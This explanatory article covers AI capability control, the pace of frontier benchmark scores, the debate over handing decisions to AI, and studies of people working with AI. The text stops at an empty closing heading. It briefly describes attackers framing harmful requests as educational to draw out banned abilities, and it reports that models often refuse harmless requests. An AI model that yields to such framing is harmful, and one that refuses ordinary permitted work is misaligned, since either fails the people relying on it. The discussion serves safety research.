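# Keeping AI capabilities within set limits as models grow stronger

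## What it means to limit what an AI system can do

Capability control is a family of methods for setting and enforcing hard limits on what anyone can get an artificial intelligence system to do. It differs from alignment, the effort to give a system aims and habits that fit what people want. A developer might delete texts on dangerous viruses from a model's training data, remove a skill from a finished model, put a filter between the model and its users, or decline to build the model at all. Capability control has become pressing because the strongest systems are general, so one model can both draft a contract and look for holes in a bank's software. It also bears on human-machine symbiosis, J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 idea of a partnership in which people set goals and judge results, because that partnership assumes people can still direct the machine.

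### How a model comes by its abilities

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Nobody writes those numbers by hand. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the program over a huge body of text, have it guess each next fragment from the text before it, and nudge the weights so that the right guess becomes a little more probable. The average error is the loss:

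loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log p over all N fragments

Here p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. With natural logarithms, a fragment given a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and one given a quarter adds 1.39. Perplexity is the same quantity with the logarithm undone. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes loss as a measure of how well a raw pretrained model compresses the information in text. Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

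The formula does not single out any subject. Some knowledge of chemistry helps in predicting the next word of a chemistry paper, and some knowledge of breaking into networks helps with a forum thread on that topic. A developer who adds data and computing power to lower the loss therefore tends to improve many abilities at once, including some that nobody asked for. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a similar point in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He writes that most modern AI techniques harness the intelligence that comes from training one predictor on a very large body of data, though they may look like a collection of techniques that each target a particular ability.

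After pretraining, developers train the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program grades the attempts, and training updates the model to make the better ones more likely. According to Kaplan, models learn in this stage both to solve science problems and write code, and to behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Pretraining loss does not measure these changes.

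### What a system can do, tends to do and may do

A capability is what an AI system can do when someone tries hard to get it to do it, whether or not it normally does. A tendency is what it does in ordinary use, and a permission is what its developer, a contract or a law allows. People find these much harder to keep apart for AI than for a locksmith, who can open the neighbours' front door but has no inclination to and would break the law by doing it. When a chatbot declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, the user learns something about its tendencies or its developer's rules, but almost nothing about whether it has the knowledge.

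Capability is also hard to define because it depends on more than the model's weights. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that what a frontier system (one of the strongest general-purpose systems of its time) can do depends on the context, the wording of the prompt and the tools around it. The same weights can do more with a web browser and a place to run code than with only a chat window. They add that most existing AI risk standards predate such systems and were written for narrow ones, whose makers could list the intended uses in advance.

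### A goal apart from alignment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "capability control" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for ways of confining a machine that might have the wrong aims. These include running it on an isolated computer or allowing it only to answer questions. Bostrom recommended them only as a supplement to alignment, because a more intelligent machine is better at finding flaws in its confinement.

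Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the term "capability control" to present-day models and are mostly concerned with human users who word their requests cleverly. They define it as interventions that set boundaries on a model's behaviour by inhibiting or erasing particular capacities, so that neither a well-meaning user nor an attacker can draw them out. They argue that alignment cannot do this because it depends on context. An answer that suits a classroom may be unethical or illegal elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting a harmful request as an educational one. A hard limit applies regardless of context. For example, they would rule out detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, whoever asks and for whatever reason.

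They sort the available methods into three layers:

- **Data.** Developers filter the training material, select it carefully from the start, or generate it. To remove an ability this way they must find almost every example that feeds it, and tracing an ability back to particular data is still an unsolved research problem.
- **Learning.** Developers change the weights or the model's internal activity. They may train the model to refuse, or try "unlearning", which aims to erase the influence of chosen examples while keeping the rest. In adversarial training, a simulated attacker tries to draw the ability out while the defender keeps updating the model against it. The result tends to hold only against attacks like the ones in the training.
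- **System.** Developers leave the model as it is and surround it with filters on requests and answers, monitors that read its written reasoning, and rules about which tools it may use.

Only the system layer can offer guarantees rather than probabilities, and only in some cases. In information-flow control, for example, the operator labels each piece of incoming information by how trustworthy it is, and software tracks those labels through to the output. The system can then block a bank transfer based on an untrusted web page. This requires reliable labels, and the tracking can take more computation than producing the answer. The system layer also doesn't work for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the filters. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that developers should combine all the layers, and that for open-weight models the most effective place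 to intervene is the training data.

A useful distinction is between suppression, which leaves an ability in the model but keeps it from showing, and removal, after which the model no longer has it. Refusal training and learning from human ratings mostly suppress abilities. Filtering training data and unlearning are meant to remove them, but researchers have found that unlearning can leave traces from which the knowledge re-emerges, sometimes by accident. Even real removal might not last, because a model may work out the harmful knowledge again from harmless facts it still has. If so, the same removal is less effective in a model that reasons better.

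Aligning a model and limiting its capabilities have different standards for success, though Siddiqui and colleagues grant that many alignment methods can be used for both. A developer can call a model well aligned if it reliably does what people want across ordinary situations, but a capability limit has failed as soon as one determined attacker gets through. Treating the limit as its own goal also encourages developers to consider measures outside training, such as controls on tools.

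Other parts of the argument are weaker. The paper conjectures that most of the "alignment tax", the usefulness that models lose in safety training, comes from capability control and not from alignment. Its evidence is that models often refuse harmless requests. But a model that refuses a harmless request has also misread what the user wanted, which is an alignment failure, so the refusals are consistent with either explanation. The paper also answers people who think a fully aligned model would be sufficient by pointing to the failings of imperfectly aligned ones, which doesn't address their claim. There is still a practical case for a backstop, because no developer has a fully aligned model.

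Another objection is that knowledge in a large model is so interconnected that nobody can remove the dangerous part without damaging general reasoning. The paper's response is a more modest aim, to make the ability require substantial resources to recover. That would stop most attackers, who have limited means, but not one with unlimited resources and full access to the weights and training data. It also leaves the problem of dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Vaccine developers need virology too, and an absolute prohibition would restrict them as much as anyone else.

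### Four places to set a limit

The three layers are based on the assumption that somebody will build and use a general model. Without that assumption, a limit can go in four places.

Developers can limit what a model learns by filtering its training data, or they can confine some of what it learns to parts of the model that can be switched off. They can also limit how broad a system is. A program trained only to predict the shapes of proteins cannot write a fraudulent email, so it doesn't need training to refuse. A company can limit who may use a system by offering a strong model to vetted customers and a restricted version to everyone else. Limits can also apply to whether anyone builds a system, or how soon. A law might cap training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, or a company might promise to stop at a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance,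 until its safeguards are strong enough.

Different parties enforce these limits. A developer can filter its own data without asking anyone, but a cap on training requires someone to monitor every developer who could break it, including some in other countries. Ziosi and colleagues allow for this by sorting safeguards into data, model and system levels, much like the three layers, and adding an "ecosystem" level beyond them.

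### Why a test gives only a lower bound

Limiting what an AI system can do requires some way of telling what it can do, usually testing. In elicitation, testers try to draw out the most a model can do by using better prompts, more attempts, extra tools, and sometimes additional training. A system's capability is the best result that any such method would produce. Testers can try only some of these methods, so their best result is a lower bound on the system's capability. A success proves that the system has the ability, but after a failure the ability may still be there, and someone may find a way to elicit it months after release without any change to the weights.

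Safeguards can also hide ability from testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that outside groups testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 through its API got a refusal when a safeguard flagged a prompt. They could score the task as a failure or pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, recorded that Opus 4.8 took over on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its main index. The scores on those tasks reflect Anthropic's rules and Opus 4.8's ability rather than Fable 5's.

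The central difficulty in proving that a limit holds is that current benchmarks often miss hidden abilities that further training or a clever prompt can bring back. One of the field's open problems, according to Siddiqui and colleagues, is developing a test that could certify that an ability is absent.

### How fast the frontier moves

Limits also have to keep up with the models. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks (nearly 40 when it was introduced) into one scale. It estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability score for each model. Globaia, a site that charts the data, explains that Epoch sets the scale arbitrarily, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

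| Release | Record-setting model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 137 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

Epoch AI calculates that the record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models. The faster growth began with "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and Epoch AI has noted that it roughly coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek show how much training after pretraining can add. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and, less than a month later, R1, which it made by further training the same pretrained base. V3 scores 133 and R1 scores 140, a difference equal to about half a year of progress at the current rate.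 A limit based only on pretraining would have treated them as the same model.

Progress in pretraining has sped up too. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models and found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, so the figure may not hold for other kinds of text.

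Epoch AI reported the score of 174 in *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026. Its trend line, fitted to models released up to June, had projected about 168 for that week. Some of the difference may come from recalculation, because Epoch refits the whole index as it adds models, which can shift earlier scores by a few points. A model's overall score can also differ from its scores in particular fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives the OpenAI model 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. A high score also does not mean that a model can work as a competent employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two top-scoring models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its staff.

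Still, rapid progress makes any fixed limit hard to maintain. GPT-5 set the record of 150 in August 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro passed it in November with 153, and by the following April two Chinese developers, Z.ai and Moonshot, had models at about GPT-5's level. If OpenAI alone had restricted that level of ability, the restriction would have held for about three months. Companies also have internal models that score higher than their public ones. Lifland (2026) noted in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that an internal model scored 186.3 in early December on Anthropic's own index, which uses a different scale, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. A limit that applies only at release does not cover such a model, or what the company does with it, before then.

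## The argument that human skill in directing AI matters most

Some people argue that as machines take over more of the work, the human skill that matters most is directing them. Much of the reasoning goes back to Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), which also contains a reason to doubt that the argument will hold forever.

### Licklider's partnership

Licklider, an American psychologist, took the word "symbiosis" from biology. His example was the fig tree and the one insect that pollinates it. The tree can't reproduce without the insect, and the insect can't eat without the tree, because its larva feeds in the tree's ovary. He wanted people and computers to depend on each other just as closely. He excluded machines that merely extend the human arm or eye. He also excluded systems that engineers had tried and failed to automate fully, where the people left to do the remaining jobs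 are, he wrote, "there more to help than to be helped".

Licklider's evidence that people needed such a partner came from the spring and summer of 1957, when he tried to log what he did during his working hours. About 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, for instance by looking for information or plotting graphs. Once he had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech over noise. Each experimenter had measured the noise differently, so he spent several hours converting their figures, and then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He was also somewhat embarrassed to notice that he chose which problems to attempt largely by how much clerical work they would take. Licklider said this sample of one was inadequate, but it gave the partnership a definite purpose, which was for the machine to take over the preparation.

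People would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle very improbable situations, which are so numerous that the chance of one occurring is too high to ignore. Computers would turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and display the results. They could also evaluate a course of action where there was enough basis for a formal statistical analysis. They would do some diagnosis and pattern matching, but would have a "clearly secondary status" in those areas.

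In 1960 a programmer had to tell a computer each step to take, whereas people usually give one another a goal and leave the steps open. Licklider expected computers to learn to work from goals too, and today's AI agents do this when they carry out long tasks using software tools. People therefore do less of the work themselves, and their part is increasingly to say what they want and judge the result.

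Licklider did not expect even that division of work to last. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". He thought machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what people then considered exclusively human, and he was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". He recommended the partnership as the best use of the time before then. A study group working for the US Air Force had estimated that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though Licklider added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500".

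### The argument in premises

The modern argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Machines supply more and more of the ability that a piece of work requires.
2. The value and safety of the result depend on human direction: how well people choose the goal, judge the output and step in when something goes wrong.
3. Directing machines is a skill that people can learn.
4. Therefore, skill in directing machines is the human skill that matters most.

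Few people dispute the first premise, given how fast benchmark scores have risen. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the three premises, because a skill can be necessary and learnable without mattering most. Better-designed machines might need less direction, and a company that declines to release a dangerous system prevents harm however skilled its customers are. The argument also requires that good human direction be the scarcest ingredient, which is plausible while machines are plentiful and few people can direct them well. In economic terms, the skill is then a complement to the machines and becomes more valuable as they spread. If machines learn to direct themselves, they become a substitute for the skill and its value falls, so the argument holds only during the interim Licklider described.

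### Using a system and controlling it

"Direction" covers skill in using a system and skill in controlling it. Using a system skillfully means getting good results from it by framing the task well, supplying the background and knowing what to delegate. Controlling it means noticing its errors, refusing bad results and stopping it when necessary. The argument depends on both skills because its second premise is about both value and safety. Without control, a person who is good at getting results will also get wrong or harmful ones faster. A person who can only catch errors may prevent damage but produce little that anyone wants.

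People who learn to prompt an AI system well don't necessarily learn to catch its serious errors. They see a better answer within seconds of writing a better prompt, but their ability to catch a serious error is tested only when the system makes one, which happens less often as systems improve. Control also takes more than skill. An accountant who can correct a wrong figure in a draft still can't recall a payment that an agent has already sent.

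*The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) describes a case in which one person had both skills. "Maya", an accountant at a restaurant chain, had three months to build a live revenue report in Power BI, a data-visualisation program she had never used. At first she pasted in code from ChatGPT and nothing worked. She did better when she asked ChatGPT what steps to take instead of asking for the finished product, and when a financial controller she met through a WhatsApp group explained how he had structured his data. These changes improved her use of the tool, but her control over it came from 15 years of restaurant accounting. She compared the output with her own spreadsheets and the company's accounts, and noticed when ChatGPT returned a whole fiscal year instead of the days she had asked for. She could judge code that she could not have written, but only because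 she had independent figures to check it against.

### Who makes the argument now

Rousse and Scapini, a philosopher and an AI practitioner, call Maya's ability "orchestration expertise", meaning the ability to guide, assess and answer for work that one has delegated to an AI system and might not be able to do oneself. They say it develops in three stages. In "awakening", an experienced practitioner realises that her old intuitions no longer fit the job. In "calibration", she experiments where mistakes do little harm, checks results against standards she already knows, and learns where the system tends to fail. In "reimagination", she asks whether the job should keep its present form. Their example is Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who built an app that adds pictures of the dishes to a restaurant menu. He then found that a general model could do the same on request, and concluded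 that the app "shouldn't exist". Karpathy also states the argument's second premise, that however much of the work agents do, "the human still needs understanding to direct them".

The evidence that orchestration is a distinct expertise is thin. Maya succeeded, but she was part of a project that one of the two authors led, and the article doesn't compare her with people who tried the same thing and failed. The article is more persuasive about a weakness in its own position. Maya could check ChatGPT's work because she had learned accounting without it, and the research that Rousse and Scapini cite suggests that AI is reducing employment most at the entry level, where people acquire such judgment. They propose apprenticeships in which novices compare AI output with known examples under a human mentor. They also concede that the orchestrator may turn out to be "a mere placeholder" on the way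 to fuller automation, and Licklider conceded something similar in 1960.

Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a prominent figure in Chinese science policy, called for human control of AI in March 2026. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), he describes agents as "new collaborative partners for humans". He thinks people are good at high-level decisions and agents at repetitive work and accurate execution. This is close to Licklider's division of labour, but Wu's remedies for the risks are mostly rules and engineering. He wants strict permissions for anything involving money or privacy, a complete record of what each agent does, and authority that starts with simple tasks and expands as trust grows. The user's part is to ask the agent for a plan and then make the final decision.

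Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science and technology, says in China Daily's *Humans must retain control of AI's development* (2026) that AI should remain "a super tool, or a tool-like partner". He leaves open whether people have "the ability to guide AI's evolution toward a form consistent with human intentions", and he looks to governance and international cooperation for the answer. Both men agree that good results depend on human direction, but neither suggests that the skill of individual users would be enough to provide it.

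### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Others reject that premise, or expect it to become false. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) uses "handoverism" for the view that humanity should survive but entrust the direction of its future to AI. A milder form covers only some decisions, and self-driving cars are the usual example. Supporters say people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. By the same reasoning, if an AI system can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any human, keeping people in charge leads to more deaths and is hard to defend.

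This became a public quarrel on November 25, 2026, when Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to think humanity will "safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems", and in many cases should. Her sources are unnamed people familiar with the discussions, so it is hard to tell how common the view is. She also cites an old company slide that describes a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, traces the slide to a 2023 presentation and doubts that it went through full corporate approval.

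Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had similarly said in a February interview with the *New York Times* that people would really want to leave "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research groups and give orders to people. But Mills also quotes him as saying that there will be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even where people make worse decisions.

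His rivals argued against his position without naming him. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on November 22 that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said earlier that month that a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" for AI if people had to give up their say over the future to get it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) quotes both remarks.

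Amodei answered within hours of the Axios story. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Constantin reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (2026) that he considers handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but has mixed views on giving it tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. Mills quotes him in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) as saying that more autonomy for such tasks is "clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives". He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

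He has a point about the products, since all three companies sell systems meant to do more work with less supervision. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, notes that Altman's comments resemble Amodei's stated position. Mowshowitz finds Amodei's denial that he supports handover consistent with his other public statements, while Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writing and the more explicit remarks of other Anthropic leaders reasonably suggest support for it.

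The distinction between governing and doing a task is sound but difficult to apply. Writing software is a task, and Claude made more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to the company's filing to go public. Some of that software helps build the next Claude, and Amodei says that "we may want limits" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. The Straits Times notes that he did not say where those limits should be. A company could delegate one reasonable task after another and find that people no longer make the important decisions, even though no one chose to hand them over.

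Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks much of the industry has already accepted that AI will sideline humans. He calls this acceptance "the silent consensus" and says people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it good. "I despise the silent consensus," he told a Harvard audience in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). His main evidence against it is that people who expected AI to displace humans would have predicted far more unemployment by now. That shows they were wrong about the speed, but they could still be right that AI will eventually displace humans.

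### When machines judge better than people

The argument is most vulnerable at its second premise. If machines become better than people at judging results, human direction may make the results worse. Simple arithmetic shows how. Suppose a machine gets a fraction p of its answers right. A human reviewer corrects a fraction c of the wrong answers but mistakenly spoils a fraction f of the right ones. Review improves the total only if

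c × (1 − p) > f × p, which is the same as p < c / (c + f)

A hypothetical reviewer who corrects 60 percent of an AI's errors but makes 10 percent of its right answers wrong would raise accuracy from 70 percent to 81 percent, but would lower it from 98 percent to about 89 percent. Review by this person starts to lower accuracy once the AI is right more than about 86 percent of the time. To improve on the 98 percent AI, the reviewer could make only about 1 percent of its right answers wrong. People can learn to direct AI better, as the third premise says, but they would have to improve about as fast as the AI does. Experiments are needed to measure how often people actually catch errors or introduce them.

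Some errors are worse than others, but this arithmetic counts them all equally. A reviewer who stops one catastrophe may be worth having even if they spoil a great many answers. Handling Licklider's rare events is therefore the part of the human role most likely to last, although it is also the part people practice least.

People can sometimes judge a result they could never evaluate by reading it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. People can trust the result without reading all those lines, but they have to trust the checking program, which is far simpler than Claude, and make sure that the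 theorem it checked is the one they meant. Legal strategies and economic policies have no such checker. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics and science. By then, people might still have the formal right to make decisions but not understand enough to use it.

Handing decisions over to an AI doesn't remove the need for human judgment either. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity" once people were satisfied that it was aligned. She asks how anyone could establish that. The difficulty is serious because people would have to judge the AI correctly at least once, at the point when it had become hardest to judge.

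Another defence of human direction is that people should decide even when machines would decide better. Amodei's appeal to legitimacy is one such argument, and Rousse and Scapini make a similar one about work. They say that delivering something to a client means promising to stand behind it and make amends if it fails, and that if people leave this to machines, nobody will be left to hear a complaint. But these arguments support a right to decide, much like citizens' right to vote without first proving their expertise, so they don't show that skill matters most.

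### One person's skill and a society's power to set limits

The word "human" in the argument can mean one person or a whole society. A skilled user can refuse an answer or end a session, but cannot decide which model a company trains next, who else may use it, or whether anyone builds it at all.

In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) argues against Amodei that a truly democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build such a technology. Instead, companies invite the public to help adjust it. Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, once gathered about 1,000 Americans to suggest changes to the principles that guide Claude, but the companies decide whether and how to use such suggestions. Lovely firmly opposes the whole enterprise, but he also reports evidence that complicates his case. Amodei told CBS in September that he would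 consider "some kind of joint governance" by democratically elected governments, though he said it would take years and worried that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a company could.

Teaching more people to control AI would not by itself give a society this power, because competition can put people who use the skill at a disadvantage. A firm whose staff stop to check their agents' work may lose business to one whose staff don't. Ball concedes that if companies run by AI begin to beat those run by people, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". The pseudonymous OpenAI employee roon, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the process is well under way and that organisations, whatever their original goals, end up "giving more of oneself to it". A careful firm can keep making its checks more easily if its competitors have to make them too,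 which requires an enforceable rule.

Several people in the November dispute reach similar conclusions. Wang, as 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic CEO怒斥让AI接管人类意志说法荒谬，并讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), finds it hard to imagine people controlling recursive self-improvement without constraints. The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks people could stay in charge by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others. By Mowshowitz's account, that would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz knows of only one alternative to handing control to AI that he considers less bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI.

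## What experiments show about people working with AI

The argument that skill in directing AI matters most assumes that this skill is separate from skill at the task itself, and that people who have it get better results with AI than the AI would get alone. Experiments can test both claims. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), which used answers from 667 people, provides good evidence that the skill exists. The evidence that human judgment improves on a strong model is much weaker.

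### A skill apart from ability at the task

ChatBench, a dataset that Chang and colleagues published in 2025, records people's answers to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants first answered three questions alone, then nine more with a randomly assigned chatbot, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They earned ten cents for each right answer.

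In a study by Riedl and Weidmann, people working alone got 55.5 percent of the questions right, compared with 71 percent for GPT-4o alone and 39 percent for Llama alone. The researchers estimate that working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and working with Llama raised it by 16, even though Llama alone did worse than the average person. The gap between the two models shrank from 32 points when they worked alone to about six when each had a human partner.

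Riedl and Weidmann needed to separate skill with the AI from ability at the questions, and both from the luck of getting easy questions. They used item response theory, a statistical method common in exam marking, which gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty:

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Riedl and Weidmann modeled each person as having two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI. They also let each question's difficulty change when AI was available. In their model, someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, and someone whose ability is one unit higher has a 73 percent chance. Different people answered the same question with and without AI, which let the researchers separate the question's difficulty from people's ability.

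Estimating two abilities per person, one for answering questions alone and one for answering them with AI, predicted the answers clearly better than estimating one, which suggests that the two abilities differ. In the full sample the correlation between them was only 0.34, but three questions are a rough measure of solo ability, and rough measurement can make a correlation look too low. Riedl and Weidmann therefore also examined people who had answered six questions alone, and found a correlation of 0.64, with a 95 percent interval from 0.48 to 0.79. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variance in one quantity that the other predicts. Solo ability therefore leaves 59 percent of the variance in collaborative ability unpredicted at the central estimate, and about 38 percent at the top of the interval.

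### Working out what the AI knows

Some people seem to work better with AI partly because they are better at inferring what information it has. Psychologists call the ability to reason about what someone else knows or intends "theory of mind", and it predicts who does well in human teams. Riedl and Weidmann had a language model score each person's messages from 0 to 5 for signs of this ability, such as supplying information the chatbot lacked, describing their own level of knowledge, or asking whether the chatbot could be wrong. People with higher scores did better with AI. The link with solo performance was weaker, and the data are consistent with no link. People also got better replies on questions where they scored above their own average, which a fixed trait such as experience with chatbots can't explain.

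This evidence is weaker than the evidence for two abilities. A clear and detailed message may get a better reply whether or not its writer was thinking about what the chatbot knew. The score also went up when people said hello, although a narrower version that left out such pleasantries showed a stronger link. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that they can't show causation, because they didn't assign some participants to think harder about the AI.

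The study's most encouraging result for the argument is that solo ability mattered less when people worked with an AI, while skill at collaborating helped slightly more on questions where the AI was stronger. On the statistical model's scale, an extra unit of solo ability added only 0.46 units once a person had an AI. If that pattern holds, better AI models will make knowledge of the task less valuable and skill at working with AI more valuable.

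This finding may not hold for newer models. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B both date from 2024, and the top score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 37 points since September 2024. When a model can answer nearly every question on a multiple-choice test correctly, even a skilled person working with it can add little.

The experiment also shows that consulting an AI can make people's answers worse. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o turned a wrong answer into a right one on 29 percent of questions and a right answer into a wrong one on 8.6 percent. GPT-4o could correctly answer most of the questions in the second group by itself. A more accurate model would mislead people less often, but it wouldn't prevent these errors, which arise in the exchange between the person and the model.

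### Advice without a conversation

Riedl and Weidmann ran a similar analysis on an older experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people could not talk to the AI. The 1,621 participants judged whether reviews of books or beers were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer, its confidence and an explanation before answering.

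| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Change where the AI was right | Change where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 87.7% | 84.0% | 91.2% | +6.3 points | −10.9 points |
| Beer reviews | 81.5% | 84.0% | 88.9% | +11.3 points | −13.2 points |
| LSAT questions | 58.2% | 65.0% | 69.3% | +24.7 points | −14.2 points |

The last two columns compare people who had advice with people who worked alone. On average, people with advice did better than both people alone and the AI alone on all three tasks, but the whole gain came from questions the AI got right. On every one of the 23 questions it got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. Participants achieved only 21 to 38 percent of the improvement they would have gained by taking the AI's answer whenever it was right and relying on themselves otherwise.

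In the chatbot experiment, people improved even on questions that their model, working alone, got right no more than half the time. Riedl and Weidmann count these questions as ones the model could not solve, and conclude that conversation lets people question the AI and build on its replies to reach answers they would not get from advice alone. That is plausible, but the chatbot may have given the right answer in some conversations. The 2021 experiment also used simpler AI and different tasks, and these differences could also explain the contrast.

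### Averages over many experiments

Most earlier research was less encouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that other researchers had published between January 2020 and June 2023. They put the results on a common scale with Hedges' g:

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation

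A g of 0.5 means that the combination of people and AI did better by half a standard deviation, after a small correction for experiments with few participants. Combinations scored 0.64 against people working alone and −0.23 against whichever was better, the person or the AI. So AI usually helped people, but on average the stronger of the two did better alone.

When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One of the studies, by Cabrera and colleagues, shows both patterns with the same design and an AI that was 73 percent accurate on each task. People identified 81 percent of bird pictures correctly alone and 90 percent with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they were 55 percent accurate alone and 69 percent with the AI, four points below the AI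 alone. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone suggests that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it.

The technology in these experiments is now dated, since most of them used AI that could only classify or predict. Their design may also have made people look worse than they are. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) reanalyzes the 74 papers behind the average. A typical experiment gave people one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers had been right. Only ten of the 74 papers included such feedback.

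When people got both feedback and explanations of the AI's answers, people and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.30). With explanations but no feedback, they tended to do worse (g = −0.31). Explanations may mostly make the AI more persuasive until people have had a chance to find out when it is wrong. The positive estimate comes from only 24 results, and its interval includes zero. None of the experiments varied only the feedback, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do.

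People also learn less about an AI's errors from feedback as the errors become rarer. Someone who works through 30 cases has a 96 percent chance of encountering at least one error if the AI is right 90 percent of the time, but a 26 percent chance if it is right 99 percent of the time.

With newer AI, people and AI working together still do better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two does better alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents collect and code experiments on generative AI, and by October they had 420 papers. The average effect size for combinations was 0.53 compared with people alone and −0.35 compared with the better of the two. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and its uncertainty range overlaps widely with that of the 2024 figure, −0.23, so it doesn't show that collaboration has become worse. Results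 were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

### Stronger models leave less to correct

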